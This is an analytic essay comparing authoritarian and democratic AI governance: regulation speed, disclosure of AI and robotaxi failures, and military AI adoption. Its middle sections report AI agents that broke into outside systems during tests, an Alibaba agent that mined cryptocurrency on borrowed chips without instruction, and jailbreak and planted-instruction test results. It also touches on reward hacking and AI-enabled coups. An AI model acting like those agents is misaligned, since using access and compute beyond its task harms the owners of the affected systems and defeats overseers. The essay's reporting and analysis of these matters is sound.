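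Companion services must undergo an additional security assessment when they launch, make major technical changes, or reach 1 million registered or 100,000 monthly users, according to a University of Cologne analysis. This focuses the regulator on the services that could harm the most people. Any state with enough trained officials could copy this rule.

### Why the EU took longer

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. The first bans, on practices such as scoring people's social behaviour, applied from February 2025, and the duties on makers of general-purpose models from August 2025. The Commission gained the power to enforce those duties on 2 August 2026, more than five years after it proposed the Act. It can evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine companies up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever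 is higher.

The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to apply in August 2026. The EU has postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that already have safety rules, such as lifts and toys. A major reason is that Europe's standards bodies had not finished the technical standards companies need. In China, the regulator and its standards committee can prepare a rule and its standard together.

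The AI Act is much broader than any of the five Chinese rules. It covers hiring, credit, schools, border control and policing. It also limits governments as well as companies, including how police may use live facial recognition in public, and rules that restrict the state writing them are harder to write quickly.

China has made slow progress on a comparable law. The State Council listed an AI law in its legislative plan for 2023, but the government then delayed it to help companies catch up after ChatGPT. The national legislature's plans for 2025 and 2026 mention AI legislation, but Legal 500 notes no official draft has appeared.

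Neither kind of regime has been consistently faster in other countries. South Korea, a democracy, passed a broad AI law in December 2024 that took effect in January 2026. Kazakhstan and Vietnam, both autocracies, passed theirs in late 2025 and brought them into force within about three months. South Korea's parliament legislated on deepfakes in election campaigns in December 2023, ten months before Singapore's did. The autocracies brought laws into force sooner after passing them, and the democracies often passed them first, but there are too few cases to draw firm conclusions from either pattern.

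### The order to withdraw two American models

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them 19 days later, on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October 2026 analysis in the legal publication Lawfare, describes the order as part of what amounts to a licensing system. Telecomlive's *US just treated an AI model like a missile* compares the order to the controls on missile guidance and advanced chips.

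The US Commerce Department did not need a new law because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets it require licences for sensitive technology and exempts most of its decisions from the usual requirements for public consultation and court review. It had used the same power in August 2022, when it sent Nvidia a letter immediately restricting sales of the company's best AI chips to China.

The order is strong evidence that someone in an open society can have the authority to restrain AI. The United States may have acted quickly partly because it behaved like an autocracy. The department faced few immediate checks, and V-Dem had already found a sharp fall in the legislature's power to constrain the president. The speed came from unchecked executive power, but democracies also grant such power in particular fields.

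But regulators much more tightly constrained by law have also acted quickly. Italy's independent data protection authority blocked ChatGPT at the end of March 2023, four months after its release and before China published its draft rules on chatbots. It lifted the ban four weeks later, once OpenAI had given users more information and more control over their data. In January 2024, thousands of voters in New Hampshire received calls that used an AI imitation of President Biden's voice. Eighteen days later, the US Federal Communications Commission ruled that a 1991 law made AI voices in unsolicited robocalls illegal.

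China can stop a company quickly. In July 2021, regulators ordered app stores to remove the ride-hailing service Didi four days after its parent company listed its shares in New York. The app did not return for 18 months. Officials' concerns about its data took time to investigate, and the case did not involve a dangerous AI model. Still, a quick stop does more good if the government can also correct it quickly when it is excessive, and the American and Italian orders both ended within weeks. There seems to be no public case of China withdrawing a leading AI model because its abilities were dangerous.

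The American method also has drawbacks, because a company can't easily prepare for an order whose criteria it doesn't know. OpenAI initially limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. By early November 2026, according to The Information, the administration was still refusing to release information about its framework for testing models. American AI companies now face a milder form of the uncertainty that Chinese technology founders have faced since 2020.

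### China's moves in the autumn of 2026

China took three steps in two months, only one of which was immediately binding. On 14 September 2026, TC260 published *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), the third version in three years, with a new appendix on managing the risks of AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. In the preface, TC260 notes signs that AI is beginning to improve itself and calls for watching whether the technology's speed and direction will exceed what humans can foresee and control. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported the same day that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the risks that Anthropic's researchers warn about. But the framework is guidance, so companies are not legally required to follow it.

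On 16 October, in Announcement No. 48 (2026), China's ministries of commerce and of science and technology proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's list of restricted exports. They invited comments until 15 November, but companies had to start registering exports of these technologies on the day of the announcement. The requirement covers selling or licensing the technology abroad and foreign takeovers of companies that own it. It also applies to exports already under way.

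Xie Xiyao and Huang Taoming (2026), of the state news agency Xinhua, report that the ministries' 14 proposed bans include technology for using AI to generate malicious code and alter it to avoid detection. The 26 proposed restrictions, under which exporters would need a licence, include AI that helps find software flaws. Installing a restricted model on a customer's computers abroad would count as an export, but letting foreigners use the model through a website, an app or an API (a connection that lets other software send it requests) would not.

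This division makes some sense for safety. A developer that keeps its model on its own computers can watch for misuse and cut off a customer, but once a foreign company has a copy, nobody in China can recall it. Yet the government also plans automatic licences for open-source releases and exempts technology that is already public. Anyone can download an open model, including the criminals the commerce ministry says it wants to stop. So the government appears to be aiming partly for safety and partly to keep valuable technology in Chinese hands.

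China prepared the announcement over months. According to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls*, officials had been privately discussing limits on foreign access to the best models since June. In answers carried by Phoenix, the commerce ministry's spokesperson said the ministry had consulted research institutes, industry bodies and major companies. Companies complied quickly. DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration by 22 October, six days after the announcement, according to a state-linked account cited in ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026).

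Like the American order in June, No. 48 relied on powers that trade officials already had. In that respect, the two cases show what any capable state can do with export controls.

The third step came on 3 November, when Wang Ruomeng, an official at the state planning agency, promised that China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for every stage of a model's life. Phoenix reported that companies would have transition periods and regulatory sandboxes, in which they can test products under lighter rules, and would have to disclose risks, accidents and security flaws. Caixin noted the next day that China still had no national law devoted to AI.

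### Do companies follow the rules?

Angela Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, argues in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that China's AI rules look strict but offer the public little protection. She sees them mainly as a signal to the industry that the government wants it to grow. Lenient enforcement may give Chinese companies a short-term advantage over American and European ones, but she warns that it could also let dangers build up until they cause accidents. Her earlier book *High Wire* (2024) describes a cycle in which Chinese regulators leave technology companies alone for years, crack down hard when the leadership demands it, and relax once the economic damage becomes clear.

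Singer and Sheehan find a similar cycle in AI policy and link it to the leadership's confidence. Between 2020 and 2022, when China's facial recognition companies led the world and the economy was recovering, the government tightened control. It loosened control after ChatGPT showed how far China had fallen behind. DeepSeek's success in early 2025 restored the leadership's confidence, which favored tighter control, but the economy was still weak, which favored looser control. Officials did tighten control of DeepSeek itself. They reportedly screened its potential investors, and some employees gave up their passports.

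Vague wording also makes enforcement uneven. China's rules on recommendation algorithms require platforms to "actively transmit positive energy", which no inspector can measure. The same rules did get platforms to add a button that turns off personalized recommendations, because anyone can check whether the button exists.

The Cyberspace Administration often enforces its rules through campaigns. In the first stage of a 2025 campaign, it acted against more than 3,500 AI products, about ten times the number of generative AI services that had completed the national filing by then. The comparison is rough, because many of the products were small apps or agents that may never have needed a full review. But in April 2026 the regulator launched another campaign, which targeted unfiled services, among other problems. Public chatbots had been required to file since August 2023, so some companies had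 apparently ignored the requirement for more than two and a half years.

Campaigns like these can reach thousands of products within weeks, which few regulators in democracies could manage, but companies have less reason to comply between campaigns. European enforcement also has gaps, as many EU countries missed the August 2025 deadline for naming the authorities that would enforce the AI Act.

### How safe are Chinese models?

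The best-known safety test of Chinese models suggests that the fast rules have not made AI safer in general. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, examined DeepSeek's R1-0528 model. When CAISI sent it overtly malicious requests with a common jailbreak, a way of wording a prompt to get around a model's safeguards, the model complied with 94 per cent of them, compared with 8 per cent for the American models it tested. Agents built on the DeepSeek model were also 12 times more likely, on average, to follow malicious instructions that an attacker had planted in their task.

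CAISI belongs to a government that competes with China, and it chose the American models for comparison. That choice matters because safeguards vary widely among American companies. In January 2025, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tested several models with 50 harmful prompts. DeepSeek's R1 blocked none of them, a large open-weight model from Meta blocked 4 per cent, and OpenAI's o1-preview blocked 74 per cent. How much effort a developer puts into safeguards seems to explain more of the difference than where it is based.

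Nor does 8 per cent make a model safe against a persistent attacker. If each attempt had an independent 8 per cent chance of success, ten attempts would succeed at least once with a probability of

1 − 0.92^10 ≈ 57%

The true figure is probably lower, because real attempts are not independent and a model that resists one request may resist similar ones. But a second attempt is rarely necessary with a model that complies 94 per cent of the time.

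Chinese regulation has done more to control what models say about politics than to stop them from helping people build weapons or break into computers. Eight of the 31 risks in TC260's test concern violations of "core socialist values", such as inciting the overthrow of the state, and Singer and Sheehan report that the regulator's audits concentrate on politically sensitive questions. The other risks include discrimination, breaches of privacy and unreliable answers. Help with weapons or hacking was not a separate category, although a question bank could include it under violence or crime. DeepSeek therefore had strong reasons to teach its chatbot to avoid discussing the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre and weaker reasons to make it resist jailbreaks. This priority reflects the type of regime, because rulers who can lose an election without going to prison have less to fear from a chatbot's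 political opinions.

Releasing models openly weakens the rules further. China regulates AI services offered to the public, but foreign users who download a model's weights run it without the official app's filters, and can remove the model's own safeguards with a little more training. The same is true of American open-weight models, but it matters more for China because its leading laboratories release so many of their best models this way.

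Newer evidence is mixed. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, had experts grade eight AI companies on safety. The Chinese companies DeepSeek and Z.ai received a D and Alibaba a D minus, but the American companies Meta and xAI also received a D. The highest grade was a C plus, for Anthropic and OpenAI. In August 2026 Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that monitors leading models from several countries, reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold. Later headlines by Gabriel Wagner and Erik Lindblad of Concordia also include signs of more caution. Z.ai released its GLM-5.3 model in stages, ByteDance set up a new safety department, and DeepSeek has worked on preventing reward hacking, in which an AI system scores well in training without doing what its developers wanted.

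Most of this caution is voluntary. Around the time DeepSeek released R1, 16 Chinese companies signed safety commitments similar to those AI companies around the world made in Seoul in May 2024. DeepSeek's risk policy dates from late 2026, about three years after Anthropic published the first of its kind in the United States. The EU has required the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks since August 2025. California has required large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks since January 2026. China has no equivalent requirement yet, so democracies were first to make binding rules on the most serious dangers of AI.

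## Does central control prevent AI failures or hide them?

Regulators can act only on failures they learn about, and developers can avoid one another's mistakes only if somebody describes them. Control over AI therefore depends on incident disclosure, which means reporting AI failures to regulators, other developers or the public. A government with unchecked power could in principle order every company to report every fault and then make all of them fix it. But it could also keep the reports to itself, and companies and its own officials may have good reasons not to send them.

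### How failures come to light

In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board, an independent federal agency, published a detailed account of the crash. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her, and its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. With the account public, other developers could check their own software for the same mistake.

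Failures can reach outsiders through at least five channels, and all five exist in some form in both systems:

| Channel | China | United States and Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory reports | Fast, but they go to the state, which rarely publishes them | Slower; the United States publishes car crash reports, but most AI incident reports stay with officials |
| Outside testers | Mostly state-approved bodies, plus a few groups such as Concordia AI | Government institutes and non-profits, usually on terms the company accepts |
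| Courts | People can sue, but have little power to obtain a company's documents | American plaintiffs can force companies to hand over documents; Europeans have weaker powers |
| Journalists | They expose companies, within limits the Party sets | They publish freely, subject to libel law |
| Whistleblowers | Some rewards for telling the authorities; going public is risky | Legal protection in the EU and in California |

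When one way of uncovering an AI failure doesn't work, another can. In 2025 a Florida jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million over a fatal 2019 crash that involved its Autopilot software. The victims' lawyers hired an expert who recovered crash data that Tesla said it could not find.

Suppose that each of the five channels has a 30 per cent chance of exposing a particular failure. If they work independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

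1 − 0.7^5 ≈ 83%

If one authority can close all five at once, they succeed or fail together, and the chance may be as low as 30 per cent. This is the main reason to expect autocracies to hide more failures. But they do not have to use that power. In 2018 hackers stole the records of 1.5 million patients from Singapore's largest healthcare group. The government held an inquiry, partly in public, and published a report of more than 450 pages that criticised named staff and weak systems.

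### The Xiaomi crash

On the night of 29 March 2025, three students were travelling through Anhui province in a Xiaomi SU7, an electric car, to sit a recruitment exam the next day. Driver-assistance software was steering the car at 116 kilometres an hour when it reached roadworks that diverted traffic to the other side of the motorway. According to a Chinese newspaper report, *三问小米SU7惨烈车祸* (2025), the software warned the driver about 64 metres before the obstacle and began to slow the car. The driver took over within a second, but the car hit a concrete post at 97 kilometres an hour and caught fire, killing all three.

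Even these few figures are informative. At 116 kilometres an hour a car covers 32.2 metres a second, and hard braking on a dry road slows it by about 8 metres a second every second. The distance it needs to stop is

32.2² ÷ (2 × 8) ≈ 65 metres

So a driver who braked fully at the instant of the warning would barely have stopped in time, and nobody reacts instantly.

The figures came from Xiaomi, whose first statement gave no details of deaths or injuries, according to Lew (2025), *Xiaomi shares fall after reports of deadly SU7 car crash*. Relatives then wrote on social media that the doors would not open, and by 1 April the crash was national news. Xiaomi later released a second-by-second timeline, which KrASIA's *Three dead in SU7 crash* describes as partial data. Tongling set up an investigation team, but police had published no findings by 7 April, according to Shangguan News, a Shanghai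 outlet. No official account of the cause seems to have appeared since.

Censors clearly did not suppress the story. Newspapers asked whether the warning came too late and whether the doors had locked. Customers noticed too, since orders for the SU7 fell to around 36,000 in April, down 55 per cent from March, according to Fortune's *Xiaomi EV sales fall after deadly crash, false advertising claims* (2025).

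The government also reacted quickly, but behind closed doors. On 16 April, 18 days after the crash, the industry ministry summoned nearly 60 representatives of carmakers. It banned terms such as "smart driving" and "autonomous driving" from their advertisements (zhangxinyue, 2025) and restricted the software updates that carmakers send to cars already on the road. The public learned this from minutes that circulated online, which two people familiar with the matter confirmed to Caixin Global (2025). In September Xiaomi recalled more than 116,000 cars because the motorway software might give too little warning (OECD, 2025).

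The relatives' complaint about the doors took longer to resolve. By May 2025 regulators were preparing new standards for door handles. In October another SU7 crashed and burned in Chengdu, and Caixin Global (2026) reports that a loss of power had disabled the door releases. The driver had been travelling at 167 kilometres an hour and police suspected he was drunk, so the software did not cause that crash. New rules require mechanical handles on the outside of cars, but they do little for people whose current cars lack them. An early public finding on the doors in the first crash might have warned those owners.

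In September 2025 six government bodies began a three-month campaign against misconduct in online discussion of cars. It targeted both false advertising and "malicious" attacks on companies, so an owner who complains about a dangerous fault cannot be sure that officials won't treat the complaint as malicious.

### What Cruise left out

Since 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report serious crashes involving automated driving or driver-assistance software. It publishes the reports, so researchers can count them, but companies may black out details they consider confidential, and Tesla has routinely blacked out its descriptions of what happened. In 2025 NHTSA relaxed the requirement, giving companies five days instead of one to report the worst crashes.

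On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about six metres. Cruise told reporters about the collisions but not the dragging. The next day its staff played the video to regulators over a poor internet connection and did not point out the dragging, although more than 100 employees already knew of it, according to lawyers Cruise later hired to investigate.

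California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it had seen the video only up to the first stop and had heard about the rest from another government agency. On 24 October, 22 days after the crash, it suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars. Cruise later paid NHTSA a $1.5 million fine for incomplete crash reports and admitted in a criminal case that it had filed a false one. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

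So a company in a democracy tried to hide a failure, but could not control everybody who had the evidence. A Chinese company would have the same motive. It might find it easier to hide a failure if local officials also wanted the city's robotaxi project to look successful, just as some officials in Wuhan wanted to keep early covid cases out of the reporting system.

The Chinese ministry acted in 18 days and California in 22, but the ministry restricted a whole industry, while California stopped one company. Tesla's Autopilot is a closer match for Xiaomi's software, because in both cases a human driver remains responsible. NHTSA opened an investigation into Autopilot in August 2021, and Tesla recalled about 2 million cars 28 months later, in December 2023. Xiaomi's recall came less than six months after the crash in Anhui. However, the American investigation gave other carmakers and drivers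 far more to learn from. NHTSA published the results of its review of 956 Tesla crashes, at least 13 of them fatal crashes in which drivers had foreseeably misused the system.

### Stranded robotaxis

On 31 March 2026, more than 100 robotaxis from Apollo Go, a service run by the Chinese search company Baidu, stopped in the middle of traffic in Wuhan. Some left passengers stranded on elevated roads. Police said the probable cause was a system fault and reported no injuries, according to the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of such cases. Four weeks later, Baidu had not commented on the cause.

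The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026), a Bloomberg report, cites unnamed people as saying that three government agencies met officials from every city with robotaxis or trials, told local governments to review their safety, and stopped issuing new permits. The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage* adds that Reuters could not verify the freeze and that the three ministries did not answer its questions. The public also learned that the freeze had ended through unnamed sources, in AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China resumes issuing robo-taxi permits after safety review*.

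Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026) compares the case with a milder one in San Francisco. In December 2025 a power cut switched off traffic lights across the city, and many cars run by Waymo, Google's sister company, stopped at junctions. Within days Waymo explained that the cars had sent its remote staff more requests for confirmation than they could handle. This was easier to admit than Baidu's fault, since Waymo had not caused the power cut. But the explanation could teach any robotaxi company that a citywide problem can overload its remote staff.

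Private meetings can spread lessons too. Officials who attended the one after Wuhan could pass them on to their own robotaxi companies, and people may speak more frankly when the public isn't listening. Since 1976, American pilots have reported their own mistakes in confidence to a system that NASA runs, and the aviation regulator usually waives the penalty. But NASA publishes the reports with the names removed so every airline can use them, while developers outside the Chinese meetings have only rumours.

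In November 2026 Baidu's head, Robin Li, said that Apollo Go's safety record was about ten times better than that of human drivers (Gasgoo, *Robin Li states at APEC that Apollo Go's safety record is approximately...*, 2026). Waymo's researchers similarly calculated that its cars had about 90 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers over 127 million miles to September 2025. Baidu's cars may well be as safe as Waymo's, but outsiders can compare Waymo's claim with NHTSA's public list of crashes, and China has no such list.

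### AI agents that left their tests

In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had got into outside computer systems during testing. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes the OpenAI case as a group of agents that attacked targets unrelated to their task. Amodei runs Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, but he says similar, less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

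Anthropic's search for such cases shows how easily a developer can miss its own failures. On 30 July it described three incidents, found by scanning about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff found a fourth incident, from January, because they were collecting records in August for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and came across some that the first scan had missed. The company then searched roughly 481 million records and found no others as serious.

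On 4 August the UK government's AI Security Institute disclosed another case, in which Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, had gone beyond its task in 9 of 43 test runs, with effects on real people and organisations. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the institute had deliberately allowed internet access, as it usually did at the time, so in reporting the case it exposed a weakness in its own methods as well as in the model. In September METR's president, Chris Painter, testified about the agent incidents at a US Senate hearing (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026).

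The companies may have disclosed mainly because the owners of the affected systems could have done it first, rather than out of candour. But that pressure exists because victims can speak publicly and legislators can ask questions.

### What Western companies hold back

Much of this disclosure is voluntary and incomplete. In May, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that one of its models was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but called the evidence in the company's February risk report inadequate. Among other problems, Anthropic had counted a missing answer to a staff survey as a "no".

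Writing for METR in October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the unredacted version of Anthropic's August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They thought the risk of catastrophe from models with harmful aims was probably low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. But examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to veto their review but removed nothing.

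The following month, Anthropic removed evidence from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. It cut most of what METR had found most informative, saying that the details could help other developers. When Liam Byrne, who chairs a British parliamentary committee, asked for the full text, the company refused. In a letter of 4 December, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026), Byrne asks for a confidential copy instead and argues that the company's reasoning reinforces concerns that AI firms put competition ahead of public safety.

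Anthropic's first explanations were not always reliable either. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that the misconfiguration, rather than misaligned goals, best explained the incidents. Anthropic later retreated from that letter. Still, METR could say publicly what kind of evidence was missing, so readers know roughly how much they cannot see.

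### What Chinese developers report

Chinese developers have published at least one comparable case. Researchers linked to Alibaba reported that, during training, an agent called ROME connected to an outside machine and used some of their chips to mine cryptocurrency, without instructions to do either. Alibaba's security software flagged the activity. The researchers described this in a few paragraphs of a long technical paper, which suggests that Chinese laboratories can discuss such failures openly when they are not politically sensitive. But there seems to be no Chinese counterpart to the searches and follow-up reports that Anthropic published, and no leading Chinese laboratory appears to have let an independent organisation examine its internal records and publish the findings.

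China's general rules for reporting cybersecurity incidents are strict. Since November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure have had one hour to report a serious incident, and other network operators have had four. An incident is serious if, for example, it exposes the personal data of a million people or costs more than 5 million yuan. If a Chinese agent broke into another company's systems and did that much damage, the authorities should know the same day. The rules probably would not apply to an agent that did little damage, or that deceived its developers without leaving the laboratory. China's rules on generative AI also require reports, but of illegal content that a chatbot produces.

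Western rules allow more time. California gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The rule covers loss of control only if it kills or injures somebody, so the agent incidents of 2026 may not have qualified. The EU requires makers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to the European Commission without undue delay. In both places, as in China, the reports themselves go to officials. China's planning agency has promised to require disclosure of AI accidents, but has not said whether companies would have to tell the public.

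China has also punished a company for not promptly reporting a software flaw to the state. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a severe flaw in Log4j, free software used across much of the internet, and told the volunteers who maintained it so they could fix it, which is normal practice. The industry ministry responded by suspending a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months. Under Chinese rules a company must report flaws in its own products to the state within 48 hours, and researchers may not give details of unpublished flaws to foreign organisations other than the maker. These rules can help the Chinese state protect its networks, but they can also keep AI developers elsewhere from learning about a danger they share.

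A hotline between governments might help. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, welcomes White House steps to set one up with China for reporting incidents. Each government would still report only what it knows and chooses to share.

### Safety or silence?

The number of reported failures depends on how often systems fail and on how many failures become public:

reported failures = actual failures × share that becomes public

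A country that has 25 AI failures and publishes 80 per cent of them will report 20, the same number as a country that has 100 and publishes 20 per cent.

The absence of any report is even harder to interpret. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a laboratory had a serious incident this year, and the public hears nothing. In an open system, where 80 per cent of incidents become public, the chance that one happened anyway is

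(0.5 × 0.2) ÷ (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5) ≈ 17%

In a closed system, where only 10 per cent do, it is

(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5) ≈ 47%

A lack of reported AI failures is good news if central control prevents them, but it is almost no evidence of safety if central control hides them. Praise from frightened citizens is similarly poor evidence that a ruler is popular.

Secrecy does not prove that a system is unsafe, though. Chinese airlines went almost twelve years without a fatal passenger crash before 132 people died in the crash of a China Eastern flight in March 2022. In 2025 the aviation regulator refused to release its findings on that crash, citing national security and social stability. Chinese airlines still have an excellent safety record, partly because they fly mostly foreign aircraft and can use safety lessons learned worldwide. AI developers have no comparable body of published accident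 reports.

Independent records can separate safety from silence, as satellites did for China's air pollution. For cars, the best candidates are insurance claims, hospital admissions and repair bills. Suppose regulators have reports of 60 robotaxi crashes, insurers have claims for 50, and 15 crashes appear on both lists. The regulators' list contains 15 of the insurers' 50, or 30 per cent. If it also contains 30 per cent of all crashes, the total is about

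60 × 50 ÷ 15 = 200

This method works only if the lists are independent. If insurers accept a claim only after the owner has reported the crash to the authorities, the lists will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low. Deaths provide another check, because they are harder to hide than minor injuries. A city that reports robotaxi deaths but hardly any injuries is probably undercounting injuries. These methods would work in any country, but researchers need access to the records, and the Chinese state controls most of them.

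Outsiders can test Chinese open-weight general AI models without permission, as the US government did with DeepSeek. These tests reveal faults in the finished model but not what happened during training or inside the company, where the most worrying incidents of 2026 took place. The best evidence of such incidents may come from the victims, because an agent that breaks into a foreign company leaves traces that Chinese officials do not control. If Chinese laboratories run equally capable agents on a similar scale and foreign security teams find no such traces, that would be a reason to think the laboratories are containing their agents well.

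## Do authoritarian armed forces adopt AI faster?

No published study appears to have measured whether autocracies put AI into military service sooner than democracies. Military AI is harder to compare across countries than chatbots or robotaxis because governments hide what their weapons can do and most armies are not at war. Evidence from a few cases, mainly China, Russia, Ukraine and the United States, suggests that fighting a war speeds up adoption much more than authoritarian rule does.

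### Reasons to expect autocracies to be quicker

An autocrat has fewer people to persuade. A Chinese company could hardly refuse its country's army as American companies have refused the Pentagon. In 2018 Google decided not to renew its contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone video, after thousands of its employees protested. In February 2026 the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic, which would not let the armed forces use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans.

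Still, these refusals delayed the Pentagon less than one might expect. Palantir and other companies took over the work on Maven, which American commands now use to find targets, and OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon. American policy does not ban autonomous weapons, but senior officials must review many of them before the armed forces develop or use them. Israel, also a democracy, used AI systems called Gospel and Lavender to suggest targets in Gaza.

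Autocracies may also find it easier to direct industry. Hvylya's *China’s Defense AI Experiments Move Faster Than the Pentagon Can Procure* summarises a Foreign Affairs article arguing that China's speed is partly structural. Beijing gives technology companies subsidies and tax breaks to adapt civilian products for the army, so the army gets advances in robotics and batteries without a long procurement process. The article calls American procurement "glacial".

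Finally, authoritarian rulers may want military AI because machines cannot mutiny. In May 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, and that December Romania's army turned against Ceaușescu. Anthropic argues that authoritarian rule has always been limited by its need for people to enforce it, and that powerful AI may remove this limit. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* warns that an army of machines could obey a single person, and that competition could push armed forces into adopting them without adequate safeguards. The warning also covers elected leaders who want to stay in power illegally. But a ruler would have to trust whoever controls the software, since a general or engineer who took it over could use the army against him.

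### What fear of a coup does to an army

Many dictators lose power to their own officers, so dictators often weaken the army on purpose, which political scientists call coup-proofing. In *Coup-Proofing and Civil War*, Sudduth describes how these measures can protect a leader from one threat but leave him exposed to another.

The political scientist Caitlin Talmadge gave the most detailed account of the damage in *The Dictator's Army* (2015). Leaders who fear a coup promote loyal officers over able ones, restrict realistic training, make decisions at the top and stop units from sharing information. Each of these habits would also make AI harder to use well:

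| Habit of a coup-proofed army | Likely effect on military AI |
|---|---|
| Promoting the loyal over the able | Fewer officers can tell good advice from bad when software offers it |
| Restricting exercises | Crews get little practice with the system, and its developers get little data |
| Deciding everything at the top | The software finds a target in seconds, then a junior officer waits for permission |
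| Keeping units apart | Nobody can combine the data that the software needs |

Talmadge's cases also show that not every autocracy has these habits. North Vietnam's leaders had little fear of a coup and built an effective army, while South Vietnam's leaders, who feared one constantly, mostly did not. In Iraq, Saddam Hussein loosened his controls over selected units after defeats by Iran in 1986, and in 1988 those units recaptured the Faw peninsula in less than two days. So her theory predicts slow or poor adoption in autocracies where the ruler fears his officers more than a foreign enemy, not in all autocracies.

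Some obstacles to adopting AI would affect any army. Lindsay (2023) argues in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* that commercial AI succeeds because of favourable institutions that war may not provide. A shopping website has a clear goal and millions of similar transactions to learn from, whereas an army faces an enemy that tries to be unpredictable. A July 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) also finds that access to data is critical to wider use of AI in military planning.

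### China's shopping list

China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) describes its modernisation in three stages: mechanisation, "informatization" (networks and data) and "intelligentization" (AI). Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests for bids that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. The PLA wanted software to detect American ships and submarines, combine data from many sensors, forecast unrest, create deepfakes and advise commanders. Most projects had small budgets, and many had deadlines of only three to six months, which suggests that the PLA was running many quick experiments.

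Distrust of officers seems to be speeding up these purchases. Probasco and colleagues think the PLA wants AI advisers partly because its leadership does not trust its officers' judgement. For years, official Chinese military writing has complained that some commanders cannot assess a situation, make a decision or handle surprises. Such commanders may also fail to recognise bad advice from a machine, so the PLA may use AI worse even if distrust leads it to buy AI sooner.

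Large language models are part of this effort. Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, found dozens of procurement documents from a six-month period that asked for tools built on DeepSeek's models. The procurement platform carries around 25,000 notices a day, so these are a tiny share, though most notices have nothing to do with software. Private firms won most of the contracts. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, from ETO, a CSET project, finds the PLA "actively adopting" commercial models, including some from Alibaba and iFlytek. Reuters found similar demand in its own search but could not verify all the documents Cheung and Lau saw.

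PLA researchers have published doubts as well as praise. Some at the PLA's artillery and air defence academy warned that a DeepSeek model sometimes gave unstable or high-risk tactical advice, such as assigning targets too aggressively. Other evaluations criticised tests for using too few cases. Cheung and Lau call the adoption of DeepSeek "nascent". The researchers' criticisms suggest that people inside the system can speak frankly about technical faults, perhaps because it is safer to criticise software than generals.

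Requests for bids show what an army wants, and perhaps what it buys, but not whether soldiers use it. Probasco and colleagues could not tell how many of the projects had produced working systems. They also report that many of the requests excluded companies less than three years old, and contrast this with Ukraine's practice and with Western programmes aimed at start-ups. But the rule had exceptions, since the PLA asked for models from DeepSeek, which was founded in 2023.

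### What the purges revealed

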